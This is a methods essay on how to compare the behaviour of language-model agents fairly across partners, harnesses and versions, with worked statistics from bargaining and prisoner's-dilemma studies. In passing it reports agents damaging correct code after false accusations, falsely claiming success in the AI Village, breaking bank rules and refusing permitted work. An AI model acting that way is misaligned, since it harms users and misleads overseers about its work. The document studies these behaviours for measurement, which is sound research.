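This design is cheap because only one player needs calls to a model, and each new model only has to play against the existing scripts. Its weakness is that a model's response to tit-for-tat may be a poor predictor of its response to real partners, which bargain, apologise and explain themselves.

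### A fixed background group

A researcher who wants livelier partners can keep a group of agents fixed and add one model at a time to it. In the grain market, she would keep B, C and D as neighbours and compare A with E as the fourth agent. A and E would then have the same neighbours, unlike A and C when they shared a market.

The 2021 test Melting Pot used this approach to measure how well agents that learn by trial and error coped with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The agent under test, called the focal agent, interacted with background agents in settings such as haggling or a labour dispute. The background agents followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional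 cooperation.

Each setting had two modes. In visitor mode, one or a few copies of the focal agent joined a majority of background agents, which tested whether the agent could adapt to existing customs. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent formed the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when outsiders joined. Contestants practised in public scenarios, but Smith and colleagues ranked the agents in scenarios the contestants had not seen, so nobody could tailor an agent to the partners it would meet there.

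The contest compared scaffolds, not models. Contestants submitted only the scaffold, so that those with larger budgets could not win by using a stronger model. To measure models, a researcher would keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. She would also need a different score, because Smith and colleagues scored an agent by the share of the whole group that cooperated, which depends partly on its partners' choices.

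Testing each model with the same background agents shows what changes when one model replaces another in that group, but not whether the same difference would appear in another group. The background agents may also behave differently towards different models. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of models tested, though each run needs calls for every agent that uses a model. Background models with public weights are safer, because a provider could replace a commercial model halfway through the study.

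People can also form the background. *Not Yet* (2026) reports three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. The first tournament had only human strategies, the second added one from each of several language models, and the third had equal numbers from people and models. But people could submit a different strategy to each tournament, so a change in the results could come from the new opponents or from people changing their strategies.

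### A round robin

In a round robin, every model plays every other model and, if the researcher includes self-play, a copy of itself. Affonso ran one with 16 models and self-play, which makes 136 pairings, and planned for each pairing to play each of 38 games five times.

Suppose the observer of the grain market pairs the four models in every combination of seller and buyer. Each seller receives 100 offers from each buyer, in five runs of 20, and the table shows the percentage the seller accepts.

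| Seller | Offers from A | Offers from B | Offers from C | Offers from D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 65 | 44 | 63 | 62 |
| B | 56 | 61 | 40 | 59 | 54 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 14 | 33 | 28 |
| D | 58 | 63 | 42 | 61 | 56 |
| Average | 55 | 56 | 35 | 54 | 50 |

She can divide these rates into parts with the social relations model, which psychologists developed to study how people behave in pairs. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites this work, including a 1984 paper by Kenny and La Voie, as a reason to treat what an agent writes as depending on its particular partner as well as its own role. The equation is

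y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij

Here y_ij is the rate at which model i accepts offers from model j, and μ is the average of the whole table. The actor effect a_i is model i's own tendency to accept, the partner effect b_j is how readily others accept model j's offers, and g_ij is the effect specific to the pair.

The actor effect is the row average minus μ, so A's is 62 − 50 = 12. The partner effect is the column average minus μ, so C's is 35 − 50 = −15. The pair effect is what remains of a cell after subtracting μ, the actor effect and the partner effect, so for A with its own copies it is 76 − 50 − 12 − 5 = 9.

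| Model | Actor effect | Partner effect | Pair effect with A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +5 | +9 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +4 | +6 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −22 | −15 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | +6 | +4 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

C accepts few offers, and the others accept few of C's. Its partner effect may simply reflect the low prices it offers. The observer can check this by adding the price to the equation, as in an acceptance function. If C's partner effect then disappears, C influenced the others through its prices.

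All the pair effects in this example come from one unusual cell, A's acceptance of offers from its own copies. A accepts offers from each of B, C and D exactly 4 points more often than B does. If the same gap held for offers from A's copies, A would accept 60 per cent of them instead of 76. This 16-point excess produces a pair effect of only 9 points because it also raises the overall average by 1 point and A's actor and partner effects by 3 points each. Replacing 76 with 60 would cut A's lead over D from 6 points to 2.

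She may therefore want to leave self-play out of the comparison, but simple averages are then misleading in another way. A accepts an average of 57 per cent of offers from the three other models and C accepts 33 per cent, a gap of about 25 points. Yet A accepts 30 points more than C when both receive offers from B, and the gap is the same for offers from D. The averages understate the gap because only A has to respond to C's offers. Fitting the equation to the 12 remaining cells avoids this error.

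The table also shows why a high rate in self-play is weak evidence that a model favours its copies. B treats its copies like any other partner, but it accepts 61 per cent of their offers and an average of 52 per cent from the others, because its copies make more acceptable offers than its other partners do on average. Affonso reports that most of the 16 models cooperated with their copies about as much as with other models, or more. The reason could be similar, since a cooperative model has a cooperative partner when it plays itself.

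### Telling pair effects from noise

Chance also affects each rate. For run r, the full equation is

y_ijr = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijr

where e is the part that changes from run to run. With one run per pair, the observer knows only the sum of g and e. With several runs, g stays the same while e varies, so the spread between runs shows how much of an apparent pair effect could be noise.

Suppose that over the five runs A accepted 17, 13, 16, 14 and 16 of the 20 offers its copies made in each run. The average is 76 per cent with a standard error of about 4 points, so an excess of 16 points is unlikely to be chance if the other cells are about as precise. If A had accepted 8, 20, 12, 19 and 17, the average would be the same, but its standard error would be about 11 points and the excess could easily be noise.

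Some pair effects appear in wording rather than decisions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) examines whether partners who describe pictures or objects to each other develop shared expressions. It compares real pairs with pseudo-pairs, made by combining the words of participants who never talked to each other. Among people, the odds of overlap were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Among agents, they were 1.26 times as high (95 per cent interval 0.99 to 1.61). But the agents' wording overlapped in at least 95 per cent of turns even in pseudo-pairs, so a pair effect would have been hard to detect.

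Researchers can identify more with a round robin than with scripted partners or a fixed background, but its cost grows with the square of the number of models. Affonso spent $1,950 on the whole study. Nine more advanced models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so Affonso tested them only against scripted partners, once per game and script.

### Random groups and random roles

A table of pairs cannot show what happens when several neighbours act together, or when agents have different jobs. In these cases, the researcher can have a program randomly draw the models for each run and randomly assign them to roles. With four models and ten roles, as in *Emergence World*, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible assignments. She cannot run them all, but in a random sample every model has, on average, the same mixture of roles and neighbours.

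If an experimenter assigns models to groups at random, the difference between the models' average results estimates the effect of the model itself. She can also estimate the effect of the group's composition by comparing a model's behaviour in groups with many copies of itself and in groups with few. To solve the reflection problem as well, she must combine random groups with scripted events.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) shows how an imbalance can arise without such a plan. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises, 14 for each model. Claude had 8 open-ended games and 6 with a deadline, while Gemini had 4 and 10. Suppose both models escalated in 20 per cent of open-ended games and 60 per cent of games with a deadline. Claude's overall rate would be 37 per cent and Gemini's 49 per cent, even though they behaved identically in each type of game. Comparing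 the models within each type of game would remove this difference, but with so few games the results would be imprecise.

The main drawback of random assignment is that it requires many runs. If A's acceptance rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher comparing two compositions needs about 36 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

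### Tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play both scripted strategies and each other in a round robin. The usual field of 24 players had two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model, which made 276 matches. Strategies that scored well then gained copies, those that scored badly lost them, and the process continued for five phases. The models knew the rules, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round.

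The chance of the game ending after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, and it affects which strategy earns more points. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. If δ is the chance of another round, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who always defects expects 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating therefore earns at least as many points when δ is 0.5 or higher. Ignoring the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, always cooperating earns an expected 30 points and always defecting 14 when the chance of ending is 10 per cent. When it is 75 per cent, the totals are 4 and about 5.3.

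Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when the chance of a match ending was 10 per cent, and in 2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose from 88 to 96 per cent, although it made only 194 decisions in the shortest matches before the selection rule eliminated it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's style with a "strategic fingerprint", the probability that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They also ran a tournament in which 12 of the 20 initial players were language models, including Claude 3 Haiku. Matches again had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the comparison shows how the fingerprints changed with the opponents.

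| Previous round | GPT-4o mini, mostly scripts | GPT-4o mini, mostly models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly scripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Only the partner defected | 15.5% | 47.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 8.9% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

GPT-4o mini was at least as cooperative as Gemini in every row with both kinds of opponent, so the difference between the models largely persisted. Their levels of cooperation changed, however, and both models became about three times as likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited them.

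Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini recognised more sophisticated opponents and adapted. But a fingerprint covers only the previous round, while the models saw up to 20 moves. A script that alternates between cooperating and defecting exploits a trusting player repeatedly, whereas a partner that usually cooperates may defect only once. A model that always forgives a first defection but never forgives a third would therefore have different fingerprints in the two fields, even though it followed the same rule in both. Each tournament also ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

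Random errors could help to separate these explanations, because they produce defections that do not depend on the partner's character. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes a condition that reverses each player's move with a probability of 10 per cent. Its tournament has 75 strategies, matches of 1,000 rounds and 20 repetitions. The strategies run in a standard software library; having a live model choose every move would require millions of model calls per repetition.

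Affonso's round robin tested four small models from OpenAI and Google under different rules. The players knew in advance when each match would end, usually after ten rounds. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 per cent, so they ranked in the same order as before despite the new opponents and rules. The order reversed for the developers' later models. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of its moves and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8 per cent.

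404 Media's headline, *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, already presents these styles as traits of the brands. The article also describes OpenAI's models as more forgiving in the final rounds of a game, but the models could not know which round would be the last, because the chance of ending was the same after every round. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead report that forgiveness increased between tournaments with different chances of ending.

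### Why rankings depend on the pool

Suppose model R always plays rock, P always plays paper and S always plays scissors. Each plays ten opponents and gets 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Field of ten | R's score | P's score | S's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 scissors, 3 paper, 1 rock | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 paper, 3 rock, 1 scissors | 2.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

R falls from first place to last although it plays exactly as before. In a round robin of just these three models, with self-play, each would score half a point per game on average. All the actor and partner effects would be zero, and the pair effects would account for every result. A single rating for each model cannot represent this. The Concordia contest ranked its agents with Elo ratings. Elo would rate these three models as equals and predict an even match between rock and paper. The top five agents in the contest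 then played one another to decide the winner, but that result also depends on which five they were.

In Payne and Alloui-Cros' tournaments, which model did better also depended on the opponents. With a 10 per cent chance of ending and mostly scripted opponents, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. In the field with more language models, both began with four copies, and Gemini grew to six while GPT-4o mini fell to three. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative model in both cases. Measures of a model's behaviour can thus be more stable than measures of its success.

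Even a ranking of behaviour can compare models that faced different partners. Affonso reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of moves and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 per cent, and suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku played against 16 models as well as the scripts, while Opus played only against scripts. Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round 50 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus's.

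If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to each kind of move as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round instead of 37. Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time, so the gap would shrink from about 32 points to 17. This correction may be too large, because some scripts cooperated more with Opus in response to its own cooperation. A fairer comparison would use only Haiku's games against the same scripts.

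### When a model knows its partner's name

A partner's name can also change how a model behaves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a game in which two models each receive 10 points per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only 0.8 back, but the partner also gets 0.8.

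GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the prompt told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other half, it falsely gave the model's own name as its partner's. The prompt also told the models to put collective welfare first, told them to put their own payoff first, or did neither. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average over 100 games, when the prompt named it as its own partner.

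| Model | Both told to be collective | Both told to be selfish | Collective, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original prompt, the partner's name made collective models less generous and selfish models more generous. With neutral instructions, it changed contributions by about half a point or less. Most of these effects shrank in the second version, in which Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the name every round and stopped asking for reasoning. Because they made these changes together, the cause is unclear.

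The averages also include each model's reaction to its partner, which had received a false name too. The first round is cleaner evidence because the models had no earlier rounds to react to. With the original prompt, the name changed first-round contributions by 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama 4.

These results do not establish that the models recognised themselves, because no condition used a rival's name and the models may have responded to having any named partner. Sonnet 4 once wrote that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested it was facing another AI, which might think differently from a human player. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) proposes that a model shows behavioural evidence of self-awareness if it changes its play when told that its opponents are "like you". The reversals in Long and Teplica's data suggest the more modest interpretation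 that the name interacts with the rest of the prompt.

Long and Teplica also ran games with four real copies of a model. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, whereas it had contributed slightly less when told this in the two-player games. The two sets of games differed both in the number of players and in whether the claim was true. To separate these effects, a researcher would keep the game the same and vary the real partner and the stated name independently, including a rival's name.

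Keeping partners anonymous prevents a model from responding to their names. Affonso's prompts referred only to "another player", so brand names cannot explain the differences between pairings in that round robin. In larger groups, neutral labels such as "Trader 2" work if the program reassigns them for each run, so that no model always has the same label.

A model may still identify an anonymous partner from its moves or, in conversation, from its style. Affonso found that Claude models used "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often in their reasoning as models from other developers. Long and Teplica cite conflicting evidence on whether models can recognise their own writing. After the last round, the researcher can ask each model which of the four models it was playing. If the models are right much more than a quarter of the time, the labels have not hidden the partners'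 identities.

Changing partners every round makes it harder for a model to guess what a partner will do, because no history builds up with any one of them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds against one opponent with 100 against changing opponents. In the second condition, the prompt also stated that the opponents changed and left out the history with each one, so a difference between the conditions could come from the changing opponents, the statement or the missing history.

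Anonymous partners are best for measuring how a model responds to what others do. If a company's agent will know which rival's model it is negotiating with, the company also needs tests with the names visible, because the name may make the agent trust its partner more or less.

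## Keeping the technical set-up equal across models

Two models can face the same partners and still be tested under different conditions. In the grain market, A's scaffold might include every earlier round in the prompt, while C's includes only the last five. If C then declines more offers, the observer cannot tell whether C is more cautious or lacks the earlier prices.

### One model, two scores

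ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same day in September 2026.

The standard harness is the same for all developers' models. Between steps, it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to save. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

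| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes Astra's score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the adapter, so how much reasoning helps in these games depends on the harness.

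Many news reports, including one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that this comparison was faulty because Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

These scores measure capability. An agent that loses track of the rules will play badly whatever its dispositions are, so the result does not show that a harness also changes what a model chooses to do.

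### Scaffolds and choices

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this with four open-weight models that served customers of a simulated bank. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five harnesses. In the basic harness, the prompt contained the bank's rules and the model called one tool at a time. Another harness made the model search for the rules, and a third had a second copy of the model review every action and message before it went out. Huyut counted violations separately from over-refusals, in which the model failed to do something the rules required.

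Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the rules, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's score varied by only 1.9 points. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is suggestive (p = 0.07). The exact ranks are unreliable because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap.

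Across all four models, the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent of cases. But Huyut scored only the actions and messages that went through, and the reviewer blocked at least one proposal in 14.1 per cent of cases, so the models may have attempted violations as often as they did without it. The lower figure is the relevant one for a bank, but a researcher studying a model's own tendency needs to count attempted violations, including any that were blocked.

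Coding agents also make different choices in different harnesses. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) falsely accuses agents of mistakes and records whether they damage correct work in response. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27 per cent of cases in the Claude Code harness and 43 per cent in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 48 and 50 per cent in every harness. The gap between the two models is therefore more than 20 points in Claude Code and 5 to 7 in OpenCode.

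The overall failure rate can also hide the effect of changing the harness. In one set of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early 66 per cent of the time and failed to act 1 per cent of the time in the ZCode harness. In Inspect, it acted too early 29 per cent of the time and failed to act 37 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate hardly changed, but an observer would call the model rash in ZCode and hesitant in Inspect.

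The evidence on refusals is weaker. Over-refusals were almost unchanged with Huyut's reviewer, at 1.4 per cent compared with 1.6 without it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models with and without scaffolds. Unnecessary refusals rose from 30.9 to 32.0 per cent when a critic was added, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Prompts, tools and memory

A scaffold can change the question without the researcher noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the same model and combines the answers. With multiple-choice questions, the splitting usually dropped the answer options, so most calls received an open question. On a sycophancy test, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. The average over the models tested rose by only 0.4 points.

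The observer can expose such changes by saving the exact text of every call and running each model in more than one format. An easy first step is to reverse the order of the options, which had a large effect on one model in SILICA. She should also reword the instructions. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network in which rewording the prompt for actions had a larger effect on how much the agents' posts differed from one another than replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o did.

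Memory can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the interface that offers these settings, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the conclusion.

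Missing memory can look like inconsistency in an action log. Suppose an agent refuses to deal with a trader who cheated it in round three, then accepts his offer in round twelve. The agent may have become more forgiving, or the scaffold may have cut round three from the prompt. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a harness can give an agent different evidence about the same events and so lead it to different beliefs. The observer should check whether the saved prompt still includes the cheating. If it doesn't, she can restore it and repeat the offer to a fresh copy of the agent.

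Extra memory can also change how a model behaves. When Huyut added 80 harmless entries of customer history to the prompt, violations rose from 9.6 to 11.1 per cent.

### Reasoning limits and random draws

Models that reason at length may reach the limit on output tokens before they name an action, leaving an empty or unreadable reply in the log. Gringras set the limit at 1,024 tokens and had to exclude 625 empty replies, 519 of which had reached the limit. With Gemini 3 Pro, a scaffold that alternates reasoning and tool calls seemed to lower the multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as wrong, but to raise it by 0.6 points if they were excluded.

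The same token limit can be ample for one model and tight for another. The log should record each reply's token count and why it ended, and the observer should repeat some of the truncated calls with a higher limit. To find out whether reasoning itself changes the choice, she has to vary the effort setting, as ARC Prize did.

Lowering the temperature can exaggerate small differences between models. Suppose two models answer with the single word "accept" or "decline", and at temperature 1 one accepts a certain offer 55 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the rates become about 60 and 40 per cent. At 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, they become 100 and 0, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 100 although neither model has changed.

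Equal settings are sometimes impossible. Gringras used a temperature of 0 wherever the interface allowed it, but GPT-5.2 does not let users set the temperature. If the observer offers several prices, she can compare thresholds instead of rates, since thresholds do not depend on temperature in this simple case.

### Filters, tiers and versions

The status code in the log does not always reveal a provider's filter, because some filters return what looks like an ordinary refusal. If several companies host the same model, the observer can send the same prompts through each of them. A refusal that appears on only one route probably comes from the host. The share of unreadable answers can also differ between hosts. Gringras could not read 3.0 per cent of Gemini's multiple-choice answers through the reseller OpenRouter, compared with 0.6 per cent through each of Google's two services.

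Developers also sell models of several sizes under one family name, and some studies, such as *Emergence World*, use the low-cost ones. Testing two sizes from each developer would show whether behaviour differs as much between sizes as between developers. If it does, the brand is a poor label for the behaviour.

Even a full product name may not identify a single set of weights. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model directly answered 21 per cent of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

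In the most widely reported result from the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent between March and June. The drop was largely due to a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime".

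An observer can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of each model and alternating between the models throughout the study, so that an update does not fall between testing one model and testing another. She should also save the model name that the interface returns with each reply. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 records, which were all of Gemini's results on sycophancy, because they were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

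### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

The model name returned with a response is only the provider's claim about which model produced it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical check that compares samples of text from two interfaces and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose the observer asks two interfaces for a fair price for a sack of grain, 20 times each, with the same prompt and settings. The first returns "10" in 15 replies and "12" in 5. The second returns "10" in 7 and "12" in 13.

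She begins by calculating how often replies match. Two random draws, with replacement, from the first interface's replies match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. For the second interface, the figure is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. One draw from each matches with probability 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.425. The distance between the samples is

D = match within first + match within second − 2 × match between them

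which here is 0.625 + 0.545 − 0.850 = 0.32. If both samples had the same mixture of answers, D would be zero.

To estimate how large D could be by chance, she then pools the 40 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and recalculates D, thousands of times. About 2.5 per cent of the random splits give a D of at least 0.32, so two interfaces that behave identically would rarely produce a difference this large.

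The published test works the same way but uses many prompts and longer replies, and it scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same character. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. The output of 11 services differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

The observer cannot tell from a significant difference alone what caused it. The host may have compressed the weights to save money, added a hidden prompt or used different sampling settings. The difference may also have no effect on the behaviour under study, so the observer should include some of her own grain offers among the prompts.

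Substitution is harder to detect if it affects only some requests. If the second interface used the other model for one request in ten, the difference in its answers would be a tenth as large, and she would need about 100 times as many replies to detect it. Cai and colleagues reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that partial substitution and compressed models are hard to detect with tests based only on text. Outsiders also have no trusted copy of a closed model for comparison, so they can test whether an interface has changed since last month, but not whether it served the advertised model then.

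### The same set-up or the best one for each

The observer has to decide whether to give all the models the same harness. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models with the same harness and with different ones. They scored how well groups of agents kept to limits on tools, files and information sharing, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Shared harness (OpenClaw) | Its developer's own harness |
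|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 kept to the limits better than Opus 4.6 when both models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, but Opus 4.6 did better when each ran in its developer's own harness, Codex or Claude Code. A company can use the first comparison to predict what will happen if it replaces one model with the other inside OpenClaw. The second is useful to a customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models, because the harness changed as well.

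Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score in Codex to the larger number of actions it took there. They did not run Opus 4.6 in Codex, so their data cannot show whether Codex also lowers other models' scores.

To answer that, a researcher has to run every model in every harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. But they chose models with similar scores and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, which makes a larger harness effect more likely. With two runs of each task, some of the changes in rank, such as those that depend on half a point, may be noise.

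A shared harness can still be unfair, since it may happen to suit the way one model tends to work. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products.

The best harness for a model is harder to define when an experiment measures dispositions rather than puzzle-solving, because a higher game score is better but no rate of accepting 12 coins is best. A researcher who adjusted each harness until its model looked careful would be measuring her own adjustments. She should choose each harness by a rule that does not depend on the behaviour under study, such as taking the one the developer recommends or the one in which the model makes the fewest tool errors on separate practice tasks.

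### The AI Village

The AI Village's set-up changes while the experiment runs. The non-profit Sage started it in April 2025 with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and gave them computers, a group chat and common goals. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* reports that Sage added new models as they appeared and retired some older ones. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. The goals changed every one to three weeks. Agents also gained automatic reminders for when they were idle and new tools, such as a search of the Village's history.

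Hindustan Times calls Gemini a "catastrophiser", describes OpenAI's models as easily distracted and reports that the Claude models improved most. But "Claude" referred to different models over the year, and the later ones had different tasks and worked alongside different agents. Technical faults also affected behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once stopped work 80 minutes early during a period of short, broken sessions, which is weak evidence of how diligent it is when sessions run properly. Kozobarich says the Village is not a controlled experiment and compares it to a field site.

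A model that stays in the Village throughout can help separate progress between models from the effects of changes in the Village. Suppose an early Claude model falsely claimed success in 8 per cent of its reports, and its successor did so in 4 per cent some months later. If the rate for a GPT model that was there throughout fell from 6 to 3 per cent over the same period, the changes in the Village could explain all of Claude's improvement. This assumes that the changes affected both developers' models alike and that the GPT model's provider had not updated it.

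Researchers can also use the Village to find situations worth testing. They could take the saved prompt from just before a false claim and give it to several models, many times each. Each model would then have the same history, tools and task, although the history would contain another model's words.

### What a report has to state

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes a harness in a standard form. Sarangi and colleagues' software saves the full configuration, random seeds and event logs of every run. A report that compares dispositions should state at least the following.

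| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version requested and returned, provider and route, dates of the first and last call |
| Prompt and tools | Full text, tool descriptions, order of the options and every variant tried |
| Memory | What the scaffold keeps, summarises or deletes, and when |
| Reasoning and sampling | Effort setting, token limit, temperature, and any setting the provider does not allow users to change |
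| Filters and reviewers | Which were active, what they blocked and whether blocked attempts count |
| Replies | Rules for reading them, number of retries, and unreadable or truncated replies for each model |
| Design | Partners, roles, number of runs and how the researcher chose the harness |
| Exclusions | Number of records removed from each model's results, with reasons |

The report should also include the scaffold's code and the raw replies. A provider can withdraw a closed model at any time, and after that nobody can repeat the calls, but other researchers can still check the counts if they have the replies.

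## Whether a measured disposition predicts behaviour elsewhere

Repeating an experiment in the same setting cannot show whether the disposition holds elsewhere. Model E's threshold for selling a sack of grain was 11 coins, one more than the sack was worth. If E generally requires slightly more than things are worth, it should also do so when it sells wool or negotiates a delivery contract.

The observer can test this by writing down a prediction from the grain data and then making offers in a setting she did not use for the estimate. She should also compare her prediction with a simple one, such as the average threshold of all the models. If the average is just as accurate, measuring E separately did not improve the prediction.

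### Traits and situations

Psychologists have long debated whether people's traits predict their behaviour. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty only weakly predict what a person does in a particular situation. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the correlation between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour at around 0.30, which means that the trait accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that such correlations rarely exceed about 0.20.

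Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists were expecting too much of single acts. One act, like one exam question, depends on passing circumstances, but these tend to cancel out over many acts. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, shows how much averaging helps. If single acts correlate with each other at r, the average of k acts has a reliability of

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

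Reliability here means the correlation between this average and the average of another k acts of the same kind. If r is 0.3, the reliability of a ten-act average is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. The formula splits the variation in single acts into a stable part, here 0.3, and a random part, here 0.7. Averaging ten acts leaves the stable part unchanged and cuts the random part to 0.07, so the stable part makes up 0.3 / 0.37, or 0.81, of the remaining variation.

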